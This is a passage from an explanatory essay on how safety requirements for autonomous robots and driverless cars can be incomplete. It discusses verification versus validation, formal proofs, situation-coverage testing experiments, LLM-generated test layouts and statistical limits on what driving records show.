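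### How the distinction depends on level

A single test can verify one requirement and validate another. Suppose, for illustration, that the courier's engineers divide the 0.1 seconds among three parts: 0.04 for the detector, 0.04 for the planner and 0.02 for the network that carries the command to the wheels. Testers first verify the planner by timing it alone and finding that it meets its limit.

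They then run all three parts together, and the command takes 0.15 seconds because messages queue between the detector and the planner. Each part meets its own requirement, but that is not enough for the whole chain to meet its limit of 0.1 seconds. The test is a verification of the chain against that limit. It is also a validation of the three lower requirements, in the sense that it shows they are inadequate.

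The same thing happens one level higher. When the testers fix the queue and drive the courier on snow, it sends the command in time but still hits a dummy, so the 0.1-second requirement is inadequate. There is no higher-level document to check the rule about not touching people against, so engineers have to ask whether the rule captures what pedestrians, passengers and everyone else on the road need.

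Pezze and Young would call several of these checks verification, because they compare one description with the next. Alexander and colleagues call it validation when a test against the high-level requirement shows that a derived requirement is wrong. The disagreement is mostly about words, but the tests do require different knowledge. Testers can find the queue with the robot on a workbench, but they need to test it on the right kind of ground to discover that 0.1 seconds is not enough.

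Leahy and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". The robot has to perceive the pedestrian, decide what to do and act on that decision. Engineers may be able to verify each step alone, but combining the results into a claim about the whole robot is much harder. Leahy and colleagues call for research on how to check that a breakdown of requirements is correct and complete.

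Engineers keep records that link each derived requirement to the one above it. Shahbeigi and Hawkins argue that engineers must also justify why the lower requirements are adequate and sufficient. A link from "command within 0.1 seconds" to "do not touch people" shows only that somebody thought the first would serve the second; to justify it, engineers would also have to account for friction.

### Mistakes that testers share with programmers

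Giving the testing to a separate team may not fill the gaps. Alexander and colleagues warn that testers may make the same mistakes about requirements as the programmers, such as false assumptions, misunderstandings of what people intended and superficial models of the outside world. The tests would then fail to cover the places where the programs are wrong.

They compare this with an experiment on N-version programming that John Knight and Nancy Leveson (later a co-author of the *STPA Handbook*) reported in 1985. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would if their mistakes were independent.

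Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose a programmer and a tester each have a one in ten chance of overlooking snow. If their oversights are independent, both will overlook it on one project in a hundred. But if they have similar training and live in the same mild city, the tester might overlook snow in seven out of ten cases where the programmer does. Both would then overlook it on seven projects in a hundred.

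The experiment compared programmers with one another, so it applies to testers only by analogy. But the case for shared mistakes in requirements-based testing hardly depends on the experiment. Both teams read the same document, which does not mention snow, so neither will learn about snow from it, however independent their training is. Separate testers can still find places where the programmers misread the document. They are more likely to find what it omits if they also have knowledge from outside it, as a tester from a snowy town would.

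### Accidents that began in the requirements

Faulty requirements have contributed to accidents. Jackson distinguishes simple programming errors, such as those in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, from disasters in which the hardware works correctly and the software meets its specification. He attributes these disasters to errors in the requirements, including faulty reasoning about the environment, and refers to a 1995 book by Peter Neumann that reports many examples.

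One of Jackson's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A light on the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, which contributed to the accident. Operators needed the light to show the valve's position, but it showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson argues that the mistake was easy to make because nobody had stated clearly what "valve shut" referred to. The light would have passed a test that checked whether it responded when the current was switched on and off.

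Reusing software can also leave it with a specification that doesn't fit its new surroundings. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost with a payload worth about 500 million dollars. Its developers had not updated every part of the design to reflect requirements that had changed since Ariane 4.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins also report that published research describes many accidents, some fatal, involving missing or misunderstood safety requirements. But collections of accidents do not show how common faulty requirements are, because they leave out systems that had faulty requirements and hurt nobody.

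Accidents are also a biased sample of engineers' mistakes, because testing removes some kinds of mistake better than others. Suppose a robot's developers make 80 programming mistakes and 20 requirements mistakes, and testing catches 95% of the programming mistakes but only 25% of the requirements mistakes. That leaves 4 programming mistakes and 15 requirements mistakes. Faulty requirements would then cause most of the robot's accidents, even though the developers made four times as many mistakes in the code. A long list of accidents blamed on requirements is therefore roughly what we would expect if step 4 is right and testing mainly finds departures from the specification, but it does not show that engineers are bad at writing requirements.

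### What a formal proof covers

One response is to replace tests with mathematical proof, which can cover every case its model allows rather than only the cases somebody tries. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) argues that testing and simulation alone are not enough to ensure that autonomous robots are correct. It surveys the use of formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying software, in projects from surgical robots to driverless cars.

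Thousands of tests might never produce the rare combination of messages that makes a braking command late, whereas a proof could rule out every such combination. Proving that R follows from D and S would also require engineers to write D down, since R does not follow from S alone. But the proof would be no evidence that D is true.

Calculating a safe following distance shows how many assumptions D may need. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second when the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It stops in 25 metres. The car behind responds after half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs about 43 metres. It follows with certainty from the mechanics that a starting gap of about 18 metres is enough. If worn tyres limit the second car to 4 metres per second squared, it needs 60 metres, and the safe gap becomes 35 metres. The gap must also grow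 if the front car can brake harder than assumed. In both cases the original proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to these cars because its assumptions about their braking are false.

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) is unusually clear about the limits of its proof. It describes a safety system for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a separate program watches for obstacles and can override that software. The system implements one of the safety requirements from an earlier hazard analysis, which was to keep a safe distance from obstacles. Specifically, the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

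The safety program has one rule. When it receives the information that something is too close, it sends a stop command and records that the robot has stopped. Benjumea and colleagues checked the program with a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program within a model of its surroundings. They verified this property:

always (believes "too close" → eventually believes "stopped").

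"Believes" here means that the program holds the statement in its memory. The property is weaker than the requirement in two ways. First, it uses "eventually" instead of "immediately", because the tool could not express explicit times. A robot that stopped after crushing the obstacle would satisfy it. Second, it concerns the program's memory rather than the wheels. The program records "stopped" straight after sending the command, so it could hold this belief while the robot was still sliding. The light at Three Mile Island had much the same fault, because it indicated what the equipment had been set to do rather than what the valve had done.

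The requirement itself is incomplete, because the inspection robot could meet it and still hit the obstacle if it were moving too fast to stop within 5 centimetres. With a friction coefficient of 0.5 and no delay, a robot can stop in that distance only from speeds below about 0.7 metres per second. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, it needs about 23 centimetres. A speed limit would solve the problem, but it would have to be specified as a further requirement.

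Benjumea and colleagues also verified the software that passes driving commands to the wheels. They proved that once the safety program requests a stop, this software replaces every command with zero speed. The proof covers a simplified model written in a language designed for proofs. The robot runs a version in a different language, so somebody still has to check that the two agree.

The developers' guarantees cover the safety program's internal decisions, but not errors in perception, delayed messages or uncertainty about how the motors respond. The safety system shares a laser scanner and a computer with the navigation software it is meant to supervise, although the developers intend to separate the two in a final version. They also note that stopping does not necessarily make a robot safe, because it may stop beside a hazard, such as a source of radiation at a nuclear site. The current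 safety program does no more than a simple hardware cut-off could, and they present it as a first step towards more complex behaviour, such as returning to a door.

They also tested the robot, which shows that proof and testing can support each other. In a simulated nuclear store, the safety program had to intervene so often that the team adjusted the navigation settings to keep the robot's paths away from unsafe areas. In a laboratory, they moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time. The simulation tests were meant to check one requirement, but they also exposed a problem in the navigation software, which the requirement did not mention. This counts a little against a strict reading of step 4, since people who run tests can notice more than whether the robot passed. But the team noticed this problem because it kept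 triggering the stop rule. A hazard unrelated to distance, such as contaminated dust on the wheels, would not have triggered that rule.

### Requirements for learned perception

The rule about stopping within 5 centimetres and the courier's limit of 0.1 seconds both take effect when the robot detects an obstacle. Suppose the courier's detector does not register a child until half a second before impact, and the braking command follows 0.08 seconds later. The courier has met the time limit, if the requirement applies at that distance. If the detector never registers the child, there is no delay to measure. The requirement protects people only if D includes the assumption that the detector finds them in time.

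Engineers can turn that assumption into a requirement on the detector, but specifying what the detector must find is difficult. Shahbeigi and Hawkins regard "pedestrian" as impossible to specify fully, but they cite several partial remedies. One is to describe a pedestrian as a jointed figure, like a moving wire model of the body, which provides at least a partial definition. Another is a structured labelling tool, which has made people's labels more consistent. Both should help, but a person in a wheelchair or under a large umbrella may not resemble the usual figure, and people who agree on a label can all be wrong.

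Shahbeigi and Hawkins say that the detector should also work in varied conditions, such as rain as well as sunshine, but they find no agreed formal definition of this robustness. Some of the researchers they cite want requirements to specify conditions such as the time of day, the weather and the type of road. This would help testers find weaknesses that an average hides. Suppose the test set has 10,000 pictures of pedestrians, 100 of them in snow. If the detector misses 50 pedestrians in snow and 50 in the other 9,900 pictures, it meets a requirement to find 99% overall but misses half of those in snow. A separate requirement for snow would expose the problem, but somebody has to identify snow as a relevant condition first, which is the original difficulty.

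Other researchers compare the detector with human perception, for example by testing how well each performs when an image is changed geometrically. A requirement to find anyone an attentive person could find is attractive because it does not depend on a list of conditions. However, testers can compare the detector with people only on the pictures they choose.

Some misses are also more serious than others. Shahbeigi and Hawkins note that missing a speed-limit sign is less dangerous on an empty highway than on a busy one, but a fixed detection rate counts both misses equally. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe research that links perception failures to the navigation failures that may follow, which would let engineers set stricter requirements where a miss could do more harm. They also report that two York guidance frameworks, one for autonomous systems and one for their machine-learning components,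 explain what engineers should demonstrate but give no detailed method for writing the requirements.

Engineers can check some assumptions while the robot is working. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects when a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as required. Designers must also specify how the vehicle should respond, such as by braking earlier, avoiding some conditions or stopping altogether. A missed pedestrian is harder to notice, because the detector's output is the same as on an empty road. A second sensor of a different type can reveal some of these misses, but not when it misses the same person.

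## Testing across situations to find missing requirements

Testers would discover the courier's trouble with snow if something other than the requirements led them to test in snow. Alexander and colleagues propose choosing tests from the range of situations a robot might encounter, as described by the roads, weather, other traffic and the robot's own state. Situation coverage is their measure of how much of that range a set of tests has exercised. A computer can generate and simulate thousands of situations, so testers may find dangers that neither they nor the designers had thought of.

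### What each kind of coverage would miss

Software testers have long used coverage measures to judge whether they have tested enough. The most basic measure is whether the tests have run every line of the program. Testers could achieve full coverage by this or any of the other measures without ever testing the courier on snow.

| Coverage of | What testers count | How they could miss snow |
|---|---|---|
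| Code | Lines, branches or modules that have run | The software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather, so three tests run every branch |
| Requirements | Written requirements with an adequate test | Nobody wrote a requirement about snow |
| Scenarios | Scripted sequences of events | In the script for a pile-up, the courier brakes on the road and never reaches the verge |
| Situations | Starting conditions, alone or combined | The testers' list of surfaces leaves out snow |

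A situation specifies how things start and how they respond to one another but, unlike a scenario, not the order of events. What happens depends on the robot's choices. If a simulated pile-up blocks the road, for example, the courier robot can move onto the verge, and the testers see how it copes with whatever is there.

The entry for situations shows the proposal's weakness, because a list of surfaces can have gaps just as a list of requirements can. Alexander and colleagues reply that writing down the kinds of terrain and weather may itself remind people of cases they had forgotten. They add that this is an indirect way of designing tests, so testers are less likely to repeat the programmers' mistakes. Both replies are plausible, and "what might be on the ground beside a road?" is surely an easier question than "what could make this braking plan fail?" But a team from a city with a mild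 climate could still forget snow. Combining the items on the lists is more dependably useful, since a computer can do that without anyone having to imagine the result.

### From 60 cells to 10,800

Alexander and colleagues work through an example with a simulated robot car. Roads can leave a junction in only four compass directions. Each road is either there or not, and a junction needs at least one, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible shapes, from a dead end to a crossroads. The car also meets four kinds of road user: cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians. If it has to meet every kind at every shape of junction, the testers must cover 15 × 4 = 60 combinations.

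The grid grows quickly as testers add to it. Suppose they include five road surfaces, four light levels, three types of driver (expert, below the standard of the driving test, and drunk) and three conditions of the robot (sound, with a sticking wheel, and in poor contact with its supervisor). The number of cells is then

15 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 10,800.

The six lists have only 34 entries in total, but a computer can combine them into 10,800 situations, more than any team would write by hand. One example is a lorry at an unlit T-junction on gravel.

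Testing all 10,800 cells may be practical in a simple simulation. Lesage and Alexander (2021), in *SASSI*, needed about five hours on a laptop for 1,000 runs of a simulated factory robot. At that rate, one run per cell would take 54 hours. Alexander and colleagues suggest that testers might want ten different runs per cell, which would take more than three weeks. A detailed simulation would be slower, and nobody could stage so many tests on a real track.

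Testers can reduce the work by covering only combinations of a limited size, such as pairs or triples. To cover all pairs, they choose tests so that every entry on each list appears at least once with every entry on every other list. There are 428 such pairs here, and each test covers 15 of them. Covering them all takes at least 75 tests, because there are 15 × 5 = 75 combinations of junction and surface and each test can include only one. By the same reasoning, covering all triples takes at least 15 × 5 × 4 = 300 tests. A real set might have to be larger than these minimums.

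Tests that cover every pair of conditions can still miss a dangerous combination of three. In a set of 75 tests, each surface appears with each junction exactly once, so 15 tests take place on snow. But there are 16 combinations of road user and light level, so at least one never occurs on snow. If the car fails only when it meets a cyclist at dusk on snow, and the tests leave out that combination, the testers will miss the fault.

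### Situations that share a cell

Testing a cell only once makes sense only if the robot would behave in much the same way throughout that cell, or at least fail in the same way. Testers call this assumption the uniformity hypothesis. Every coverage measure relies on it, usually without anyone saying so.

One test may not represent every situation in a cell labelled "snow". By the earlier stopping calculation, a courier travelling at 10 metres per second with a 2-second warning needs a friction coefficient of about 0.27 to stop in time. It would therefore stop on snow with a coefficient of 0.3 but hit the child on snow with a coefficient of 0.2. A tester who simulates only the snow with the higher coefficient will fill the cell without finding the collision.

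Alexander and colleagues give the example of a robot car that ignores a vehicle's length and turning circle. It might try to turn at the same time as a lorry whose back wheels swing into its path. The car fails only if the two vehicles approach from particular directions at suitable speeds, and the grid specifies neither. At a crossroads, the car can enter by any of four roads and leave by any of the other three, which gives 12 routes. A lorry that enters by a different road has nine possible routes, so a single cell contains 108 pairs of routes. If only one pair causes the crash, ten runs with randomly chosen routes have about a 9% chance of including it, and even then the timing may be wrong. Testers could therefore fill all sixty cells without seeing the fault.

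They could add routes to the grid, but then the same problem would arise with speeds. They need a reason to think that the robot's behaviour changes at the boundaries between cells and not inside them. Alexander and colleagues suggest that this reason could come from past problems with similar robots, from an abstract model of how a robot makes decisions, or from breaking down a description of the environment step by step. All three draw on the same knowledge that hazard analysts use, so they can leave the same gaps as hazard analysis.

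If testers tick the grid's cell for "lorry at a crossroads" whenever a map contains both, they may tick it for a run in which the car went near neither. Alexander and colleagues therefore prefer to tick a cell only after the car has met the lorry during a run, for instance when it has had to change course to avoid it. They admit that software to detect such encounters could be difficult to write. They also advise against relying on any coverage measure alone, since a program that generates tests only to fill cells may produce undemanding ones.

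### Deciding what counts as a failure

Testers can't write down the correct behaviour for each of 10,800 situations, but they can have software check every run against a few high-level safety requirements that apply everywhere, such as a ban on the courier touching anyone while moving above a certain speed. If the courier sends its braking command on time but still hits someone above that speed on snow, the run fails. This shows that the derived requirement for when to send the command is inadequate.

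Tests will miss any harm that these few requirements leave out. The courier that fled from the ice-cream van hit a fence but no people, so it would pass a check for contact with people. A simulated robotaxi that blocked an ambulance would also pass, unless the tests checked for delays to emergency vehicles. A gap here is less worrying than one in the derived requirements, because harms are easier to list than the ways they can happen.

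### Comparisons with random testing

Generating situations at random and running all of them is a fair baseline for judging how well filling a grid works. Researchers can compare the two methods by seeding faults (deliberately putting mistakes into a robot's software) and counting how many each method's tests reveal. Alexander co-wrote all the studies described here, but several of their results went against his proposal, which lessens the concern about bias in its favour.

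H. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, built a simple simulation of a car looking for a target on a road network, with parked and moving cars in the way. Their grid used three distances: from the start to the target, from the last junction to the target, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. Dividing each into six levels gave 6³ = 216 cells. One program generated 20,000 random maps and simulated a map only if it belonged in an empty cell. For comparison, a second program had the same computing time but simulated every map it generated. Both programs ran each map they simulated once with each of seven seeded faults, such as halving the distance at which the car looked for road markings. The researchers repeated the experiment five times.

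| Average result | Filling the grid | Random maps |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | About 80% | 36% |
| Seeded faults found, out of seven | 7 | 7 |
| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | About 27% | About 20% |

Filling the grid revealed slightly more faults per map than random testing did, but it found none that random testing missed. The clearest difference was in two faults that affect overtaking, which showed up about 16 percentage points more often. Hawkins and Alexander think this is because the maps chosen for the grid had longer journeys, with more chances to overtake.

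The comparison was not very sensitive, because the car had an accident in about a third of runs even with no seeded fault. Hawkins and Alexander counted a fault as found if the car had any accident while the fault was active, so even a harmless fault would have been "found" about a third of the time. Seven harmless faults would have produced roughly 2.3 finds per map. They had seeded 20 faults but used only seven that were easy to trigger, because the car's own mistakes would have hidden the others.

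Across sets of maps that filled between 38% and 68% of the grid, higher coverage was only weakly related to finding more faults. Differences in coverage accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how many runs revealed a fault. However, situation coverage is meant to reveal faults that earlier maps missed, and finding such a fault need not raise the share of runs with a fault, because that share is an average.

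Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, moved to CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. A robot car with a camera met one other vehicle at a T-junction. The researchers defined 12 combinations of routes and eight environmental factors, such as road friction and fog, each with six levels, which together make about 20 million situations. Their program counted how often it had used each level and chose less-used levels more often. They report that it triggered about as many seeded faults as random generation but revealed more about the car's weaknesses in unusual conditions.

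They had seeded large faults, and a subtler fault might have separated the methods. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, repeated the experiment to find out. The car normally reacted to another vehicle if its detector was at least 70% confident. Tahir and Alexander had raised this threshold to 95%, and Proma and Alexander raised it to only 80%. They also softened two other faults, which made the car ignore vehicles away from the middle of the picture and brake too late. They expected situation coverage to do better this time, but random generation revealed more failures with both sets of faults. (They read the earlier results, too, as favouring random generation, where Tahir and Alexander had reported rough equality.)

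This result is stronger evidence against that particular method than against the general idea. The program balanced how often it used each level but not each combination of levels, and a random generator that picks every level equally often will produce a similar mix. The researchers also scored methods by the number of failures, so a method could score well by triggering one fault many times.

### Why rare faults matter

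Situation coverage could have a large advantage over random testing in some conditions. Suppose a fault appears in every map that belongs in one cell, and the generator produces such a map only once in 10,000 attempts. A program that generates 20,000 maps and simulates the first to fall in each cell has about an 86% chance of catching the fault. A program that simulates 218 random maps, the average number in the 2019 experiment, has about a 2% chance. The grid helps because generating a map takes much less computing time than simulating it, so the program can search many maps for the unusual ones.

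Filling the grid has an advantage over random testing only if the fault is rare and the grid records its cause. If the fault depends on the speed of an oncoming car and the grid records distances, filling the grid gives no advantage. If the fault is common, random testing will find it anyway. Simulating 218 random maps will almost certainly catch a fault that appears in one map in ten, but has an 80% chance of missing one that appears in one map in a thousand.

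Most of the seeded faults were of the common kind. One, for example, shifted the points the car steered towards, wherever it was driving. A missing requirement is likely to be different, because it does no harm until the robot meets a condition that nobody provided for. It is also an absence, whereas researchers seed faults by altering something that exists. They can halve a sensor's range, but a car that was never designed for snow has no software for snow that they could alter.

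An experiment could imitate a missing requirement more closely by taking a mature robot that copes with snow, removing everything that depends on the snow requirement, and giving the robot to testers who don't know what is missing. The testers would have to write their own lists of conditions, because much of the question is whether they would include snow. None of these experiments did this, so they show that situation coverage has little or no advantage in finding damaged software, but not whether it is good at finding missing requirements.

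### Faults that nobody planted

Better evidence on missing requirements comes from problems found by accident. In *Testing Autonomous Robot Control Software Using Procedural Content Generation*, Arnold and Alexander (2013) borrowed methods that video-game makers use to create landscapes automatically. They generated 500 random situations for a simulated robot that used an established method of avoiding obstacles. Each map had up to five other robots, none of which tried to avoid other robots. Software scored each run for danger so that the researchers could study the worst ones in detail.

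The run with the third-highest score revealed a flaw in the method itself, which makes a robot slow down near obstacles. In this run the obstacle was another robot driving towards it, and it could have escaped only by speeding up. It slowed down, and the two collided. Nobody had seeded this fault, and the software was working as designed. The derived rule, though seemingly safe, was wrong for a situation its designers had apparently not considered. This is the kind of discovery hoped for in the 2015 report, but Arnold and Alexander made it with random situations and no coverage target.

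Lesage and Alexander found gaps in a hazard analysis of a factory arm that carries metal parts between a workbench and a welder. Instead of a safety cage, the arm has a sensor that stops it when someone enters. They had first analysed the system with STPA, a method in which analysts look for unsafe commands. Their software then checked each simulated run for three hazards and two unsafe commands. They compared six search methods, one of them random, with 1,000 runs each. Every method triggered all the hazards and unsafe commands and covered between 54.1% and 55.0% of the possible pairs of conditions, so the guided searches gained almost nothing over the random one. Proma and Alexander point out that those searches looked for safety problems, not for pairs of conditions not yet covered, so the experiment did not test whether coverage is a useful guide for searching.

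In the simulation, hazards often occurred without either of the unsafe commands that were supposed to precede them. In some runs, the operator and a stationary arm collided. The analysts had not treated the operator's movement as a command because nothing in their model controlled the operator. None of the commands their software monitored concerned the arm's speed, either. The arm could also reach outside its area and hit someone there. In all these cases, the analysts had listed the harm but not the events that led to it.

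Lesage and Alexander accept that limits of the simulation could explain some of these hazards. For example, the operator stayed in one place during each run, so a "collision" with a stationary arm may mean only that the simulator started the two in contact. Even so, the runs prompted them to re-examine an analysis they had thought adequate.

In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) tested a mine-surveying drone in a simulation built from laser scans of a mock-up mine. Their grid had 32 situations, one for each combination of five yes-or-no factors: a corner on the route, an obstacle, a waypoint near a wall, total darkness and a person. They judged the drone by two high-level requirements, to avoid collisions and to slow down near people. They then used HAZOP guide words to choose three faults to seed. "Late", for example, became a 3-second delay in detecting a person. The tests revealed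 all three faults, but without a comparison with randomly chosen situations, we can't tell whether the grid helped.

The drone also crashed with no seeded fault. In total darkness it flew for a while using its depth camera, then turned a corner and hit a bar. The testers found this failure because their grid of situations included darkness. Their fuller description of the mine also included dust, moisture, airflow and methane, which they left out of the grid to keep the number of situations manageable. Dust could plausibly interfere with a depth camera too, but these tests would not show it.

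### What a simulator can contain

A simulator can surprise the people who made it when the things they programmed interact in ways they didn't expect. Arnold and Alexander programmed walls and moving robots, but they did not script the encounter in which slowing down was the wrong thing to do. Running more situations will not, however, reveal an effect that nobody has built into the simulator.

This is why the courier in the snow could pass its tests. Tahir and Alexander complain that some simple simulators leave out road friction. In such a simulator, a picture of snow would not affect braking, so the courier would stop as well as on a dry road. Proma and Alexander describe two people carrying a large sheet of glass along a corridor. A robot detects the people but mistakes the glass for a gap and tries to drive between them. To reproduce this, the simulator's makers would have to model both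 the glass and how each of the robot's sensors fails to detect it.

Testers can vary friction instead of listing surfaces, just as engineers can write a requirement in terms of grip. Friction is one of the eight factors in the T-junction experiments, and a tester who tries every level of it will include ground as slippery as snow without having thought of snow. But varying friction tests only snow's effect on grip, and snow also hides the edge of the road, covers cameras and brings children outside with sledges.

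A simulator can also report dangers that don't exist. Lesage and Alexander's simulator counted any contact between arm and operator as a collision, however gentle, because it didn't model the mass of either. Engineers can check false alarms like this afterwards, but to find dangers the simulator leaves out, they need trials and observation in real places. They can then add what they find to the lists.

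### Scenarios from language models

Engineers can ask language models to suggest situations to test as well as hazards. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) tried this with a simulated robot in a round room. The robot had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles, and had learned to do so by trial and error in millions of random layouts.

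Two fairly small models ran on a laptop. One wrote a layout, the other criticised it, and the first revised it. The simulator then ran the layout 50 times. If the robot succeeded in 45 or fewer runs, had more than 24 collisions or reached less than three-quarters of the tiles, the first model wrote a similar layout next. Otherwise, it wrote one unlike its recent layouts. The models produced 512 layouts, which were run 25,600 times in total. The researchers compared these with two sets of 512 random layouts, one with 1 to 10 obstacles and the other with 5 to 10.

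The robot failed more often and had more collisions in the models' layouts than in the random ones, but the models' layouts covered less of the range. They often had obstacles arranged in circles, lines, arcs and diamonds, and they usually had 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most allowed. Sometimes they exceeded the limit of 10 obstacles.

This makes the comparison hard to interpret. If the random generators picked each permitted number equally often, their layouts had on average 5.5 or 7.5 obstacles and 10.5 tiles. A robot with twice as many tiles to visit and more objects in its way has more chances to fail, however they are arranged. A third set of random layouts, always with 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, would have shown how much the model's arrangements contributed to the failures. The robot had also trained with obstacles of a single size, while the test layouts could include some three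 times as large, so some failures in crowded rooms were to be expected.

The tests uncovered what looks like a missing requirement. The robot cannot tell when obstacles have boxed it in, so it either keeps trying until its time runs out or pushes an obstacle aside. A designer who saw this could require the robot to recognise when it is trapped and stop. Hodge and colleagues do not show that testing with random layouts would have missed this problem.

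The layouts show clear signs of repetition. Two of the three lowest-scoring layouts were versions of the same idea, a dense cluster of obstacles near the start. According to the model's description, the revised version thinned the cluster to reduce crashes, which is an odd aim for a stress test. Hodge and colleagues observe that small models can get stuck on a few themes and suggest switching between models for variety. Larger models may produce less repetition, but this experiment did not include any.

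The layout format also limited the models. They could specify only the positions, sizes and angles of obstacles and the positions and numbers of tiles. The format had no field for a wet floor, for example, and if a model added one, the checking software would reject the layout as an error. This restriction is sensible when the aim is to run valid tests overnight on a laptop. But engineers who want to know what they have left out should ask the model before they settle the format, and should also read the entries that the checker rejects.

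## Estimating the danger that has not been found

Engineers will leave things out of a simulator, just as they do with a list of requirements, but they may still be able to estimate how much danger is left without knowing what it is. An insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn next year without knowing how any of the fires will start. If a robot has worked for long enough and hurt hardly anyone, perhaps it doesn't matter much that its list of requirements is incomplete. Step 5 of the argument allows for a separate reason to trust the list, and a record like this would be that reason.

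### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, the standard for dangers that arise without a fault in the car, sorts scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether the car is safe in them. The courier robot could have a scenario in each area.

| | The courier is safe | The courier is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the scenario | A dry road | Ice, until they have dealt with it |
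| Engineers don't know the scenario | A street covered in confetti, which it happens to cross without trouble | Snow on the verge |

Hodge and colleagues explain that verification concentrates on known unsafe scenarios. Engineers test the boundary between conditions where the car fails and conditions where it is safe, to show that they have dealt with the hazards on their list. Validation concentrates on unknown unsafe scenarios. The standard requires engineers to search for these, for example with simulations and randomised scenarios. Once they find one, they can fix or avoid it. They must also produce evidence that the residual risk is acceptably low.

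That evidence is hard to produce for unknown dangers. Engineers can count the dangers they have found, but they can't tell from that count how many are left. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticises industry standards for emphasising specifically identified hazards and for assuming that a person supervises the vehicle. One alternative is to measure how often the robot harms anyone, whatever the cause, since this rate includes harm from unknown dangers as well as known ones.

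### The rule of three

Suppose a robot makes n trips without hurting anyone. Its chance of causing harm on a trip, p, may still be above zero, because the robot may have been lucky. If the trips are independent, the chance of n harmless trips in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

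When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, engineers can be 95% confident after 3,000 harmless trips that the robot causes harm on no more than one trip in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 harmless trips in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. The rule also means that a harmless year cannot rule out an average of up to three harms in the next year of the same work, however large the fleet.

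In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the 2013 rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years.

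A single death during those miles would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the required distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars were safer than human drivers would take much longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, testers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so testing for them takes less driving, and 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to demonstrate the human rate of reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish the cars' safety before release through test driving alone.

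### What the miles have to have in common

Companies now have far more than a hundred cars. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. This doesn't complete their test, because Waymo's published rates combine deaths with serious injuries, and their calculation makes three assumptions that a real fleet doesn't satisfy.

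Counting miles this way assumes that the software stays the same. Quartz (2026) gives Waymo's total up to March as over 220 million miles, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, 275 million miles would take more than 16 months. Waymo updated its software in both April and June 2026 to address newly found dangers. Strictly speaking, each update restarts the count. Engineers could reasonably reply that most updates leave most of a car's behaviour unchanged, so the old miles still provide some evidence. But to judge how much, they need to know what the update changed, and they can't learn that from a count of miles.

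The calculation also assumes that the conditions stay the same. Waymo's miles come from Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, where it seldom snows. If 10,000 of those miles were on snow and nobody was hurt, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 300 injury crashes per million miles on snow, compared with Waymo's overall rate of 0.67. The good record elsewhere would provide almost no information about the situation in which the courier failed.

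Finally, the calculation assumes that the miles are independent, but cars that run the same software can all fail in the same way at once. Koopman, quoted in Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, contrasts this with human drivers, whose reactions vary. He says that if 98% of a fleet of a thousand cars cope with a citywide emergency, a lot of cars are still in trouble. The San Francisco power cut was such an emergency.

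For citywide events, it makes more sense to count days than miles. Five cities provide 1,825 city-days in a year. If no citywide emergency led the cars to harm anyone in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/1,825 such events per city per day, or about 0.6 per city per year. Putting ten times as many cars in each city would multiply the miles by ten but would not change this bound.

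### Many rare dangers

Engineers rarely get a record with no dangerous events. They usually have to fix the cause of one and send the robot out again. How much a fix lowers the total risk depends on how that risk is divided among the dangers. Koopman (2018) illustrated this in slides for a NASA workshop. The numbers in the table are smaller than his, but the reasoning is the same.

| | Ten fairly common dangers | 10,000 very rare dangers |
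|---|---|---|
| How often each one occurs | Once in 10 million miles | Once in 10 billion miles |
| How often any of them occurs | Once in a million miles | Once in a million miles |
| Expected events in 100 million miles | 100 | 100 |
| Expected appearances of each danger | 10 | 0.01 |
| Dangers seen at least once | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Risk removed by fixing every danger seen | Nearly all | About 1% |

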